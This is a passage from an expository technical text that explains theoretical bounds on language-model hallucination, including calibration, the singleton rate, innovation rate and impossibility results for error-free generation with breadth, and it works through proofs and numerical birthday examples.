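The source is chosen before the training data are generated, but the proof works in the opposite order. It fixes the training data, which also fixes the model, and treats the source as unknown, weighting each possible source by its probability given the data. Both orders give the same probabilities, and this one makes it easy to use the fact that the model can't distinguish true unseen statements from false ones.

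In real text, the unseen statements have total probability $p(U)$. The proof shows that the model gives nearly this much probability to false statements, minus any reduction due to miscalibration.

The distribution $p^{\Pi}$ averages probability within each of the model's own groups. If a group contains both seen and unseen statements, the unseen ones can lose probability to the seen ones. Each seen statement adds at most the average probability of the unseen statements in its group to this loss, and by regularity that average is at most $1/|U|$ in expectation. The expected loss is therefore at most $|O|/|U|$, where $O$ and $U$ are the sets of seen and unseen statements. This ratio is at most $\rho$ because all seen statements are true and all false statements are unseen.

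Calibration comes in at the next step. No set of statements can differ in probability between $p^{\Pi}$ and the model by more than the miscalibration, so

$$\hat p(U) \ge p^{\Pi}(U) - \text{Mis}$$

A well-calibrated model must therefore give the statements it has never seen a total probability of about the missing mass.

Some of those statements may be true. Writing $F$ for the set of true statements, the expected probability that the model gives to unseen truths is

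$$\mathbb{E}\left[\hat p(F\cap U)\right] = \sum_{y\in U}\hat p(y)\,\Pr(y \text{ is true} \mid \text{training data})$$

By regularity, the probability on the right is the same for every unseen statement. It can't exceed $|F|/|U|$, which is at most $\rho$, so the whole sum is at most $\rho$. This bound holds whether the model spreads its guesses over millions of statements or concentrates them on a few, because no unseen statement is more likely to be true than any other.

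Averaging and lucky guesses reduce the bound by at most $2\rho$ in expectation. Kalai and Vempala use Markov's inequality to get a bound that holds in nearly all cases. A non-negative quantity exceeds $k$ times its average with probability at most $1/k$, so the reduction exceeds $3\rho/\eta$ with probability at most $2\eta/3$. Allowing a further $\eta/3$ for an unlucky singleton rate gives a total failure probability of at most $\eta$.

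The second half of the regularity assumption, equal expected probabilities, is needed only for the averaging step. Kalai and Vempala also prove a bound without it, but in that bound the term $3\rho/\eta$ is multiplied by the number of training documents. With a million documents, $\rho$ equal to one in a million and $\eta = 0.01$, that term would be 300, making the bound useless. Das and Srivastava later removed this dependence on the size of the corpus.

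### Two numerical examples

Suppose a model learns from a million documents, the singleton rate is 0.20, the miscalibration is 0.03, and we want a bound that holds with 99 percent probability. The table compares statements that have a million falsehoods per fact to statements that have only 364, the number of wrong dates for each correct birthday.

| Term | A million falsehoods per fact | 364 falsehoods per fact |
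|---|---|---|
| Singleton rate | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Miscalibration | − 0.03 | − 0.03 |
| $3\rho/\eta$ | − 0.0003 | − 0.82 |
| Sampling error | − 0.006 | − 0.006 |
| Lower bound on the error rate | 0.16 | below zero |

In the first case, at least about 16 percent of the model's statements are false. The miscalibration accounts for most of the difference between this figure and the singleton rate. For a model with a miscalibration of 0.20, the bound would allow an error rate of zero. Kalai and colleagues mention one such model, which repeats randomly chosen training documents and so never makes an error. Because it gives no probability to unseen statements, which make up about 20 percent of real text, its miscalibration is at least about 0.20.

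Unlike calibration, a low cross-entropy loss does not force a model to make errors. Kalai and Vempala show this by starting with any model that hallucinates and building a new one that writes only the word "yay" 99 percent of the time and otherwise draws a document from the original. The new model hallucinates less than 1 percent of the time. Its loss is higher by at most $\ln 100$, or about 4.6 nats per document, which is a small increase for a long document. But the new model is badly miscalibrated, because almost no real documents consist of the word "yay". The rescaling described earlier would remove nearly all of the added loss in one step.

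This form of the theorem is almost uninformative for birthdays. The term $3\rho/\eta$ is 3/(364 × 0.01), or about 0.82, so the bound would be only about 0.17 even if every birthday in the training data appeared just once and the model were perfectly calibrated. Accepting a 10 percent chance of failure instead of 1 percent reduces the term to 0.08, and the bound for the model in the table becomes 0.08. Strictly speaking, even these bounds are too high, because birthdays are not perfectly regular. A post that gives Ana's birthday rules out the other 364 dates for her.

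Calibrated models may still often invent birthdays. The bound is weak here because the proof uses Markov's inequality, which must allow for the model's lucky guesses being concentrated in a few possible worlds. If the source mentions everyone equally often and birthdays fall evenly over the year, the earlier steps of the proof show that averaging and lucky guesses reduce the bound by at most 2/365 in expectation, or about 0.005. With thousands of unrelated strangers, the lucky guesses would average out, and the reduction would rarely be much larger. Kalai and colleagues later proved a version for questions and answers that covers birthdays.

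### A calibrated model that reaches the bound

One might hope to prove that calibrated models must make many more errors than this. Kalai and Vempala rule that out with a simple algorithm:

1. Store every fact in the training data and compute the singleton rate.
2. With probability $1-\text{sr}$, state one of the stored facts, chosen uniformly at random.
3. Otherwise, state one of the unseen statements, also chosen uniformly at random.

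Only the guesses in the last step can be false, so the error rate is never above the singleton rate, $\text{sr}$. The model uses at most two probabilities, one for stored facts and one for unseen statements. To be calibrated, it only has to give the unseen statements the right total probability. It gives them $\text{sr}$, so its miscalibration is at most the error of the Good–Turing estimate. In the example with a million documents, the model would state a remembered fact 80 percent of the time and guess 20 percent of the time. Nearly all the guesses would be false, and with 99 percent probability its miscalibration would be at most about 0.007.

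This would be a very poor language model because it mentions Einstein's birthday no more often than that of someone who appears in one obituary, and storing and sampling the statements would be extremely inefficient. But it shows that calibration alone never requires an error rate much above the singleton rate. Calibration also does not guarantee an error rate that low, since a model that draws uniformly from all plausible statements is calibrated but almost always wrong. The singleton rate is thus a minimum error rate for calibrated models.

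The algorithm also separates memory from guessing, which the bound alone doesn't do. It stores every fact seen once and never gets one wrong when it draws on the store, so all its errors are about things missing from the data.

### Arithmetic

Kalai and Vempala distinguish arbitrary facts from systematic ones, which follow from rules that a model can learn. Their example of a systematic fact is the inequality 17 < 252395, which may well be absent from the training data. Most inequalities between large numbers that are in the data probably appear only once. The singleton rate for such statements could therefore be close to 1, but the theorem doesn't imply that a calibrated model will get them wrong.

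The proof assumes regularity, meaning that every unseen statement has the same tiny probability of being true. This assumption fails for number comparisons, because they follow a rule. A model that has learned the rule can classify 17 < 252395 as true and 252395 < 17 as false without having seen either. The probability of being true is then near 1 for some unseen statements and near 0 for others, so the model can put all of the missing mass, the probability that belongs to unseen statements, on the true ones. If it doesn't, the error has another cause, such as a network that learned the rule badly, and many researchers would call it a reasoning error rather than a hallucination.

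Many facts are partly arbitrary and partly systematic. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) observe in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* that, under the original assumptions, a model can discover essentially nothing, because the statements it makes that were not in its training data are true with a probability of at most about $\rho$. But chemists can tell that some untested compounds are more promising than others, and a model trained on the right data can too, to some extent. The theorem applies when the training data give no such hints about whether a statement is true.

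### References and other repeated facts

The theorem applies to each type of fact separately, with slightly larger error terms. Kalai and Vempala imagine that half of all posts about people's lunches report something that appears nowhere else. A calibrated model would then be wrong in about half of its statements about lunches.

References to research papers are different, because authors want their work to be found. Even a paper that nobody cites usually appears on its authors' websites, in their CVs and in several indexes. Suppose the training data contain a million references, each equally likely to be to any of 100,000 papers. Each paper then appears ten times on average, and the missing mass is about $e^{-10}$, or 0.00005. The theorem therefore does not imply that a calibrated model will invent papers, except perhaps very recent ones. The same holds for the capitals of countries, which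 models rarely get wrong, as Kalai and colleagues note.

Yet models often invented papers. In *When calibration goes awry*, the abstract of a 2024 talk, Kalai called references a notorious source of hallucinations and noted that the Good–Turing estimate for them is small. He and Vempala suggest limited capacity as one possible cause. A model may have many more parameters than there are papers, but those parameters must also store everything else the model has learned. If that is the cause, looking references up in a database should help, even if the database contains only training data. Such a database would not help with an arbitrary fact absent from the training data.

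The number of facts that appear only once is harder to estimate for a corpus that covers much of the web. Kalai and Vempala point to documents such as minutes of public meetings, which contain many unremarkable details that nobody repeats. They also observe that in many collections, a constant fraction of the distinct items appear exactly once, however large the collection grows. The singleton rate can still fall as the corpus grows, because it divides the number of facts seen once by the number of training examples, not by the number of distinct facts. For example, if the number of distinct facts grows with the square root of the corpus size and half of them always appear only once, a corpus 100 times as large has a singleton rate one tenth as high.

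Counting singletons in a real training corpus would not reliably estimate how much the corpus missed, because the Good–Turing estimate requires independent draws and developers remove duplicates before training. If they removed every repetition, each remaining fact would appear exactly once and the singleton rate would be 1, even if the original corpus had missed almost nothing.

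## Extending the error bound to questions and to "I don't know"

Kalai and Vempala's theorem applies to a model that writes statements unprompted and never replies "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues extend it to models that answer questions and may decline to answer. They do this by showing that a calibrated model that often fails to tell true statements from false ones must also often produce false ones.

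### A language model as a classifier

We divide the plausible texts into a set $V$ of valid ones and a set $E$ of errors, and again assume that real text contains no errors. The model's error rate is $\text{err} = \hat p(E)$, the probability that a text it generates is false.

Now imagine an examiner who flips a coin. On heads, the examiner shows a text drawn from real text. On tails, the examiner shows an error, with all errors equally likely. The task is to label each text as valid or not. Any language model can do this without further training if we label a text valid whenever

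$$\hat p(x) > \frac{1}{|E|}$$

The threshold is the probability with which the examiner picks any particular error after tails. The rule therefore compares two explanations of a text, that it came from the model's distribution or that it came from the pool of random errors. Let $\text{err}_{\text{class}}$ be the share of the examiner's texts that this rule labels wrongly. Then

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{class}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

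This is Theorem 1 in the 2026 *Nature* paper and Corollary 1 in the 2025 preprint. The last term is the gap from the rescaling argument, $\delta = |\hat p(T) - p(T)|$, where $T$ is the set of texts above the threshold. Pretraining should make $\delta$ small.

Suppose there are ten true statements, all equally common in real text, and 1,000 false ones, so the threshold is 0.001. A model has seen eight of the true statements. It gives each the correct probability of 0.1 and spreads the remaining 0.2 evenly over the 1,002 statements it hasn't seen, which get about 0.0002 each. The classifier accepts the eight statements and rejects everything else. It misclassifies only the two unseen true statements, which the examiner shows with a total probability of 0.1. Since $\delta$ is zero, the bound is 0.2 − 0.01 = 0.19. The model's actual error rate is just under 0.20.

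### Proof of the bound

The proof treats texts above and below the threshold separately. Above the threshold, the classifier's mistakes are the errors it accepts. The examiner shows each of these errors with probability $1/(2|E|)$, and the model generates each with probability greater than $1/|E|$. The probability that the model generates an error above the threshold is therefore at least twice the probability that the classifier makes a mistake there.

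Let $B$ be the set of texts at or below the threshold. The classifier's mistakes in $B$ are valid texts that it rejects. The examiner shows them with total probability $p(B)/2$, so twice the mistake rate is $p(B)$. The model gives $B$ a probability of at least $p(B)-\delta$. Only a little of this can go to valid texts, because there are at most $|V|$ of them in $B$ and each gets at most $1/|E|$. The rest goes to errors:

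$$\hat p(E\cap B) \;\ge\; p(B) - \delta - \frac{|V|}{|E|}$$

Adding the two parts gives the theorem. The factor of 2 can't be raised much, because $\text{err}_{\text{class}}$ is one half when the classifier can do no better than a coin flip, and no error rate can exceed 1.

The proof makes no use of the model's architecture or of next-word prediction. But the inequality alone doesn't imply that models err. In lecture notes, Kalai and colleagues apply it to three models that never do:

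- A perfect copy of real text has $\delta = 0$. Its classifier rejects only valid texts with probabilities of at most $1/|E|$, and the term $|V|/|E|$ covers those.
- A model that always writes "I don't know" leads to a classifier that rejects every other valid text. But real text uses the phrase much less often, so $\delta$ is close to 1 and the bound falls to zero.
- A model that draws uniformly from all valid texts has $\delta = 0$ and classifies perfectly, as long as errors outnumber valid texts.

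Building the first or third model requires knowing exactly which statements are true, so the bound constrains a model only when the model can't learn this from its training data.

### Adding questions

To cover questions, Kalai and colleagues replace each text with a prompt $c$ and a response $r$. Prompts arrive with probabilities $\mu(c)$, and each has its own set of valid responses $V_c$ and errors $E_c$. The examiner now draws a prompt and shows either a response from real text or a random wrong one. With one over the smallest $|E_c|$ as the threshold, the same proof gives Theorem 2:

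$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{class}} - \frac{\max_c |V_c|}{\min_c |E_c|} - \delta$$

The theorem assumes that the training data consist of valid dialogues whose prompts follow the same distribution as the questions the model will receive. Kalai and colleagues concede that this is unrealistic and expect more errors when the assumption is false.

For arbitrary facts, they assume that each question has a fixed list of possible answers, and that the correct one is uniformly random and independent of the other questions. In real text, the reply to question $c$ is the correct answer with probability $\alpha_c$ and "I don't know" otherwise. Both replies count as valid. The singleton rate $\text{sr}$ is now the number of questions whose answer appears exactly once in the training data, divided by the number $N$ of training examples. "I don't know" replies count towards $N$ but not as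 answers.

Theorem 3 states that, whatever the training algorithm, with probability at least 99 percent

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta$$

The 2 in the second term is the number of valid responses to each question. The third term allows for an unrepresentative sample.

### The bound for birthdays

Take 100 million training examples about birthdays, a singleton rate of 0.20 and $\delta = 0.02$. Each question has 364 wrong answers, so

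$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 0.20 - 0.0055 - 0.0146 - 0.02 \approx 0.16$$

At least about 16 percent of the model's responses are false. With only a million examples, the sampling term would be 0.118 and this lower bound would fall to about 6 percent.

Each birthday has only 364 wrong dates. This small number made Kalai and Vempala's bound almost useless, but it weakens the bound in Theorem 3 by about half a percentage point, because the theorem assumes that the correct answers to different questions are independent.

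Kalai and colleagues illustrate the theorem by saying that if 20 percent of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least 20 percent of birthday facts wrong. This illustration leaves out the theorem's correction terms, and the 20 percent that appear once must be a share of training examples, not of distinct facts.

### Why unseen answers reduce the classifier to guessing

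Kalai and colleagues' proof of Theorem 3 shows that the classifier does no better than a coin flip on questions whose answers are not in the training data. Like Kalai and Vempala's proof, it treats anything missing from the training data as still undecided when training ends.

Suppose the classifier accepts $k$ of the 365 possible dates for a stranger's birthday. The correct date is equally likely to be any of the 365, so the classifier rejects it with probability $1-k/365$. On average, it accepts a fraction $k/365$ of the wrong dates. The examiner shows correct and wrong dates equally often, so the expected misclassification rate is

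$$\frac12\left(1-\frac{k}{365}\right) + \frac12\cdot\frac{k}{365} = \frac12$$

Accepting more or fewer dates makes no difference. Summing twice this rate over the unanswered questions gives the missing mass, which the singleton rate estimates.

The averaging would fail if a single unanswered question made up much of the total, but the training data almost certainly include an answer to any common question. With 100 million examples, a question that appears with an answer more than about once per four million examples on average is very unlikely to be missing.

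The coin-flip argument also fails if the training data contain hints about the answer. Uzunoglu and colleagues prove that the plausibility of the candidates then determines the ratio of true to false guesses. If each candidate has an even chance of being true, the model produces on average one truth per falsehood. For strangers' birthdays, the ratio is 1 to 364.

### A calibrated model that makes few more errors

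Theorem 3 comes with an upper bound. Kalai and colleagues construct an efficient algorithm whose model has $\delta = 0$ and, with probability at least 99 percent, satisfies

$$\text{err} \;\le\; \text{sr} - \frac{\text{sr}}{\max_c |E_c| + 1} + \frac{13}{\sqrt N}$$

For the birthday example, this is about 0.201, while the lower bound with $\delta = 0$ is about 0.18. So the theorem determines the lowest error rate of a calibrated model to within about two percentage points.

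Like Kalai and Vempala's algorithm, this one memorises the answers in the training data and guesses at random where it has none. But its model keeps the real frequency of each question and replies "I don't know" to each one as often as that reply appears in real text. The model is also calibrated at every threshold, which is more than the lower bound requires.

### Abstentions in the training data

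The algorithm just described shows why a model can still invent birthdays even if its training data contains many examples of people saying "I don't know". Those examples reflect what the writers knew. A model that imitates them learns how often people decline each question, which may have little to do with whether the answer was in its own training data.

Suppose people who are asked for a certain woman's birthday give it 70 percent of the time and otherwise say that they don't know. A calibrated model that has never seen the date will also say that it doesn't know 30 percent of the time, and will invent a date the rest of the time.

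Adding abstentions to the training data lowers the error rate that the theorem measures, but only because the model answers less often. Suppose we add 100 million examples in which someone says "I don't know" to the original 100 million. The number of singletons stays the same, so the singleton rate falls from 0.20 to 0.10. The calibrated model now declines about half the time, and about 10 percent of its responses are false. About 20 percent of the dates it gives are still false. To avoid these errors, the model would have to decline the particular questions whose answers it doesn't know, and imitating other people's abstentions doesn't teach it which ones those are.

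### Models that cannot represent the answer

Missing data are only one reason why a classifier might fail. Another is that no setting of the model's parameters can make the necessary distinction. Write $\text{opt}$ for the lowest misclassification rate that any model of a given type can achieve with any threshold. Theorem 2 then holds with $\text{opt}$ in place of $\text{err}_{\text{class}}$. If each prompt has exactly one valid response, so that abstaining counts as an error, Kalai and colleagues prove a version without $\delta$. With $C$ choices per prompt, Theorem 4 is

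$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\left(1-\frac1C\right)\text{opt}$$

The proof uses a threshold chosen at random between 0 and 1, so the classifier accepts each response, right or wrong, with the probability the model gives it. It therefore rejects correct responses at the model's error rate. Averaged over thresholds, the misclassification rate is at most $\frac{C}{2(C-1)}$ times the model's error rate, so at least one threshold must satisfy the same bound.

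Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with a trigram model, which predicts each word from only the previous two. The correct completion of "She lost it and was completely out of…" is "her mind", and that of "He lost it and was completely out of…" is "his mind". The previous two words are "out of" in both cases, so the model gives each completion the same probability after either sentence. Any threshold on probability therefore misclassifies two of the four combinations. With $C=2$ and $\text{opt}=1/2$, the error rate is at least one half. Neither more data nor giving up calibration would help.

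Modern models have similar blind spots. In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. Language models receive the word as a few tokens, such as D/EEP/SEE/K, rather than letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to write out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and counted one D. If the two models had similar training data, as Kalai and colleagues assume, the difference suggests that V3's errors came from the model itself rather than from a fact missing from its training data.

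Limited memory can cause errors even about facts that the training data contain. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) studies a classifier that must recognise a set of random facts among a vastly larger number of plausible falsehoods. The classifier may treat everything outside the training data as false, so it never has to guess about unseen facts. If it accepts every fact and stores $b$ bits of information per fact, it must also accept about a $2^{-b}$ fraction of the falsehoods. With 2 bits per fact that is a quarter, and with 10 bits it is about one in a thousand.

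This result applies to any classifier, including a language model with a threshold. The first half of the proof of Theorem 1 shows that a model whose classifier accepts a fraction $q$ of the errors generates errors at a rate of at least $q$, whatever its calibration. Without more memory, the model can lower $q$ only if its classifier also rejects some true facts. Guo and Li tested the prediction by fine-tuning a 2-billion-parameter model to recognise 10,000 random identification numbers or real book numbers. The information it stored was within 14 to 22 percent of the theoretical minimum for its error rates. These were recognition tests, so they don't show how often a model would invent a book number when writing freely. But they make limited memory a more plausible explanation for invented references, which the singleton rate doesn't explain.

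### Hard computations and unfamiliar questions

Some questions have answers that follow from a rule but take too much computation to find. The preprint's example is a prompt asking for the decryption of a coded message. If the code is secure, no efficient program without the key can tell the correct decryption from a random message much better than by flipping a coin. Kalai and colleagues say that a classifier $\beta$-breaks the code if it mislabels at most a fraction $(1-\beta)/2$ of the examiner's cases. If the language model's classifier doesn't $\beta$-break a code with $M$ possible messages, the model gives false decryptions at a rate of at least

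$$1 - \beta - \frac{2}{M-1} - \delta$$

With a million possible messages and $\beta = 0.01$, the error bound is about $0.99-\delta$. "I don't know" counts as a valid reply, so a model could avoid the errors by always declining to answer, but its $\delta$ would then be large.

Models also err on questions unlike those in their training data. Kalai and colleagues suggest that "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?" may mislead some models for this reason. They explain such errors only by analogy with classifiers, which also do worse on unfamiliar cases. Theorem 2 doesn't directly bound these errors, because it assumes that training prompts and later questions have the same distribution.

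### What a model without these errors must look like

The bound can also be solved for $\delta$. For arbitrary facts it becomes

$$\delta \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \text{err}$$

In the birthday example, a model that gives false dates in only 1 percent of its responses must have a $\delta$ of at least 0.17. The proof also shows that the model must assign less probability than real text does to responses below the threshold, and therefore more to those above it.

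Where the classifier must fail, as it does for birthdays absent from the training data, a language model that does not err cannot be calibrated. The preprint omits this condition, which makes its conclusion too strong, because a model that perfectly copies real text is calibrated and never errs.

Even with this extension, the bound doesn't make errors inevitable. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know". It never hallucinates, and because it would decline most ordinary questions, it would have a large $\delta$ on them. In a talk on this work, Vempala said that post-training could in principle reduce hallucinations to zero.

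In the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues write that aligned models "should be poorly calibrated" because they should not hallucinate. The calibration they mean is $\delta$, a weak form of generative calibration, not confidence calibration.

The two kinds of calibration are easy to confuse because they coincide in a multiple-choice test where every question has one correct letter and the model can't decline to answer. If real text always gives the correct letter, the average probability of a group of options in real text is the fraction of them that are correct. The preprint reprints charts of GPT-4's calibration before and after reinforcement learning, which come from such a test.

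Once a model can decline to answer, it can have perfect calibration of one kind but not the other. Suppose a model responds to every question answered in its training data just as real text does, and says "I don't know" to all the others. It says this more often than real text does, and the excess equals the missing mass, so its $\delta$ is about 0.20 in the birthday example. But every date it gives is correct, so if it reports 100 percent confidence in each one, its confidence calibration is perfect.

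## Whether giving up calibration removes the errors

A model that declines every question it can't answer makes no errors, but it isn't generatively calibrated. A miscalibrated model can also err as often as a calibrated one, for example if it answers "1 January" whenever it is asked for a stranger's birthday. Whether miscalibration reduces errors depends on how it changes the probability the model assigns to statements absent from the training data.

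### Innovation

Das and Srivastava call a model's total probability for such statements its innovation rate. If $U$ is again the set of unseen statements, the innovation rate is $\hat p(U)$ and the missing mass is $p(U)$. A model innovates if its innovation rate is above zero. Anyone with access to the training data can estimate the rate by sampling statements from the model and counting the new ones.

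If the training data contain no errors, every false statement is new, so a model that hallucinates must innovate. The converse holds with high probability. Let $U$ be the set of unseen statements and $K$ the largest number of true statements that any possible source contains. If all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, each is true with probability at most $K/|U|$, so any new statement the model can produce is false with probability at least $1-K/|U|$. With a million truths and a trillion unseen statements, the chance that an innovating model never hallucinates is at most one in a million.

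A calibrated model innovates whenever the missing mass is positive. In that case, some unseen statement has a positive probability in real text, and a calibrated model gives that statement the average probability of its group, which is also positive. Innovation in turn implies hallucination with high probability, whether or not the model is calibrated.

Das and Srivastava also bound the rate of hallucination. For any $\eta$ between $K/|U|$ and 1, with probability at least $1-\eta$ given the training data,

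$$\hat p(H) \;\ge\; \hat p(U)\left(1-\frac{K}{\eta\,|U|}\right)$$

where $H$ is the set of false statements. In the example with a million truths and $\eta = 0.01$, the bracket is 0.9999, so nearly all of the model's new statements are false. The bound has no term for miscalibration.

We can use this to see when miscalibration helps. Suppose a model has seen equally common statements that together make up 80 percent of real text, and spreads the rest of its probability evenly over a vast number of unseen statements. The table compares a calibrated model with three that each misplace a probability of 0.1.

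| Change from the calibrated model | Innovation rate | Miscalibration | Approximate error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0 | 20 percent |
| Moves 0.1 from unseen to seen statements | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 percent |
| Moves 0.1 from one half of the seen statements to the other half | 0.2 | 0.1 | 20 percent |
| Moves 0.1 from seen to unseen statements | 0.3 | 0.1 | 30 percent |

Kalai and Vempala's lower bound on the error rate, the singleton rate minus the miscalibration, is about 10 percent for all three miscalibrated models. The bound holds for each, but only the model that innovates less has an error rate close to it.

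### What the weaker assumptions cost

Das and Srivastava keep the first half of Kalai and Vempala's regularity assumption, that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. They drop the second half, about equal expected probabilities. The bound based on innovation still doesn't depend on the size of the corpus, so more data doesn't lower the bound for a model that keeps innovating at the same rate.

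Dropping the assumption has a price when we return from innovation to missing mass. Das and Srivastava prove that

$$\hat p(U) \;\ge\; \frac{p(U)}{K+1} - \text{Mis}$$

The factor $1/(K+1)$ allows for a group that contains one unseen statement and up to $K$ seen ones. If the unseen statement has all of the group's probability in real text, averaging can leave it with only $1/(K+1)$ of that probability. With a million truths, the first term on the right is at most about one in a million, so any realistic miscalibration makes the bound negative. Das and Srivastava say the result recovers Kalai and Vempala's conclusion qualitatively. The innovation rate itself is much more useful for numerical predictions.

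A second bound puts the model's hallucination rate at $\hat p(U)/(K+1)$ or more. It holds with probability at least $1-K/|U|$, which is higher than the first bound can guarantee. A model that spreads its new statements widely can't have most of them among the few truths, and one that concentrates on a single new statement has almost certainly picked a false one. With a million truths and an innovation rate of 0.20, however, the minimum hallucination rate is only about two in ten million.

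Under these assumptions, a model can rule out hallucination only by never innovating. This holds even if the model has a search tool. Das and Srivastava suggest treating the documents it can retrieve as further training data, so a model with search still innovates if it makes statements that appear in neither those documents nor its original training data.

Their experiments support the link between the innovation and hallucination rates, though only for very simple models. They trained n-gram models, which predict each word from the few words before it, on synthetic biographies. The two rates were exactly equal, as they had expected for data with so little structure. They then trained n-gram models on 2,350 customer reviews and asked human and AI judges whether each generated text could be a review. The share of texts judged not to be possible reviews closely followed the innovation rate,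 but this test measures whether a text makes sense more than whether it is true.

### Validity and breadth

Repeating the training data is an extreme way to avoid errors. Computer scientists have used a model called generation in the limit to study how much a generator must leave out to stop making errors. Kleinberg and Mullainathan introduced the model in 2024, and *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2026) describes it as follows. A "language" is an infinite set of strings, which we can think of as all the valid statements. An adversary picks a target language from a known list and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, so that every string eventually appears. After each one, the generator must output a new string. It never learns whether its outputs were valid, and it succeeds if, after some finite time, all its outputs are valid.

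The list may be infinite, as long as it is countable, meaning that we can number its languages 1, 2, 3 and so on. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a generator can succeed on every such list. This was surprising because earlier work had shown that a learner often can't identify the target language from examples alone. Their generator succeeds by gradually restricting its output, and may end up producing only a tiny part of the language.

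A generator may have to leave out valid outputs to stop making errors. Suppose an adversary shows it examples from a target that contains either all positive whole numbers or all except one. A generator that always outputs a number larger than any it has seen or produced will eventually pass the missing number, if there is one, and make no more errors. But no generator can settle on exactly the right set of possible outputs for every such target. To be right if 1 is the missing number, the generator must eventually exclude it, so the adversary can hold back 1 until that happens. The adversary then shows 1, holds back the smallest number not yet shown, and repeats. Every number eventually appears, so all of them were valid, yet the generator keeps excluding valid numbers.

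Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, prove a general result of this kind for training data drawn at random. They call a generator consistent if, as the data grow, the chance that it can produce anything invalid or already seen goes to zero. It has breadth if the chance that it can produce every unseen valid string goes to one. No generator in a very wide class can have both properties on a collection whose languages no learner can identify from examples. The class includes every program that writes one token at a time, even if it uses other software as a tool.

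Their proof turns a generator with both consistency and breadth into a learner that identifies the target language. The learner must be able to check whether the generator could produce a given string, which is possible for token-by-token generators. Later work by the same researchers and others removed that requirement. If breadth is not required, a consistent generator exists for every countable collection of languages, and its probability of failure falls exponentially with the number of examples.

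This theorem shows why giving up calibration may not remove every error. A calibrated model has breadth because it gives every true statement the average probability of its group, which is positive. A model can also have breadth without being calibrated, for instance if it can produce every true statement but with probabilities quite different from those in real text. The theorem still applies to such a model, so the model must also give up breadth to avoid every error.

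Both of the theorem's requirements are very strict. A generator counts as inconsistent if it can produce even one invalid string, however rarely, so the theorem doesn't imply any minimum error rate. A generator lacks breadth if it omits a single valid string. In the example with whole numbers, a generator that at step $t$ allows every unseen number above $t$ eventually makes no errors, and at each step it omits only finitely many valid numbers. Kalavasis and colleagues show that generators that must eventually stop changing their set of possible outputs remain subject to the theorem's limit even if they may omit finitely many valid strings, but the generator in this example keeps changing its set.

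### How much breadth an error-free generator can keep

One way to measure breadth is to list the target's strings in a fixed order and take the fraction of the first $n$ that the generator ever produces, as $n$ grows. In earlier work, Kleinberg and Wei proved that a generator can always achieve at least one half while making only finitely many errors. Even a generator that knew the target couldn't guarantee more, because the adversary could claim about half of the strings by showing them first. If the generator produces $C$ strings for each one it sees, the limit rises to $C/(C+1)$. By this measure, avoiding errors in the long run doesn't reduce the breadth a generator can guarantee.

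But a generator could cover half of a language overall and still produce almost nothing on certain topics. Kleinberg and Wei therefore place strings as points in a space, as language models do when they represent text by lists of numbers, and require good coverage in every sufficiently large region. The best possible coverage then depends on the list of possible languages. In one dimension, for every value from 0 to one half, they construct a list with a target for which that value is the best possible. A single generator can still achieve the best value for every target there. In two or more dimensions, a generator may have to do worse on some targets to do its best on others.

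*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) shows that letting a generator make errors forever doesn't increase its breadth on countable lists under the first measure, since generators already reach one half with finitely many errors. For every error rate above 0, there is an uncountable collection on which a generator can achieve that rate but no lower one. There is also an uncountable collection on which a generator can avoid errors but can cover only a vanishing fraction of the target, even with no limit on its errors.

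All these results are about what happens eventually, given an unlimited number of examples. We can't use them to work out how often a model trained on a particular corpus will be wrong.

### Choosing between two models

*No Free Lunch* (Wu, Grama and Szpankowski, 2024) gives an impossibility result for a finite sample, again without assuming calibration. The learner sees only true statements and must choose one of two given models. In the simplest case, the training data come from a set $A$, one model writes only statements from a set $A_1$, and the other writes only statements from a set $A_2$. The three sets do not overlap, so the data give no reason to prefer either model. Whichever model the learner tends to choose, the true statements might be those in $A$ and the other model's set. The learner then has at least an even chance of choosing a model that is always wrong, even though the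 other is always right.

To answer the objection that these training data are irrelevant to the choice, Wu and colleagues construct a harder case. Half of the training data are statements that the good model would make. The other half are drawn from a large random selection of the bad model's statements, which happen to be true. This selection is a vanishingly small part of what the bad model can say, so the bad model is still wrong essentially all the time. The learner could tell the two models apart only by noticing that statements from the selection repeat. If the selection has many more than $2n^2$ members, where $n$ is the sample size, a repeat is unlikely. For any rule the learner uses, there is a case of this kind in which it picks the bad model with probability greater than one third.

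A learner that may output any distribution can avoid errors by copying its training data. Wu and colleagues exclude this trivial solution by requiring the model to be as informative as the source. One of their measures of information is the probability of statements outside the training data, which for a model is the innovation rate. They show that a learner can meet this requirement with few errors if it knows enough about the possible sets of facts.

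How much it must know depends on the VC-dimension of those sets. This is the largest number $d$ of statements for which every combination of true and false is possible. To keep the error rate below $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\eta$, a sample of the order of

$$\frac{d\ln(1/\epsilon)+\ln(1/\eta)}{\epsilon}$$

is enough. For birthdays, $d$ equals the number of people. We can pick one date for each person, and any combination of these dates may be correct, but two dates for the same person can't both be. The learner therefore needs more examples than there are people, which leaves little missing mass if the source mentions everyone about equally often. For facts that follow a simple rule, $d$ can be small, and the learner can make many new statements with few errors. The method isn't computationally efficient, however, and it assumes that the learner knows in advance which sets of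 facts are possible.

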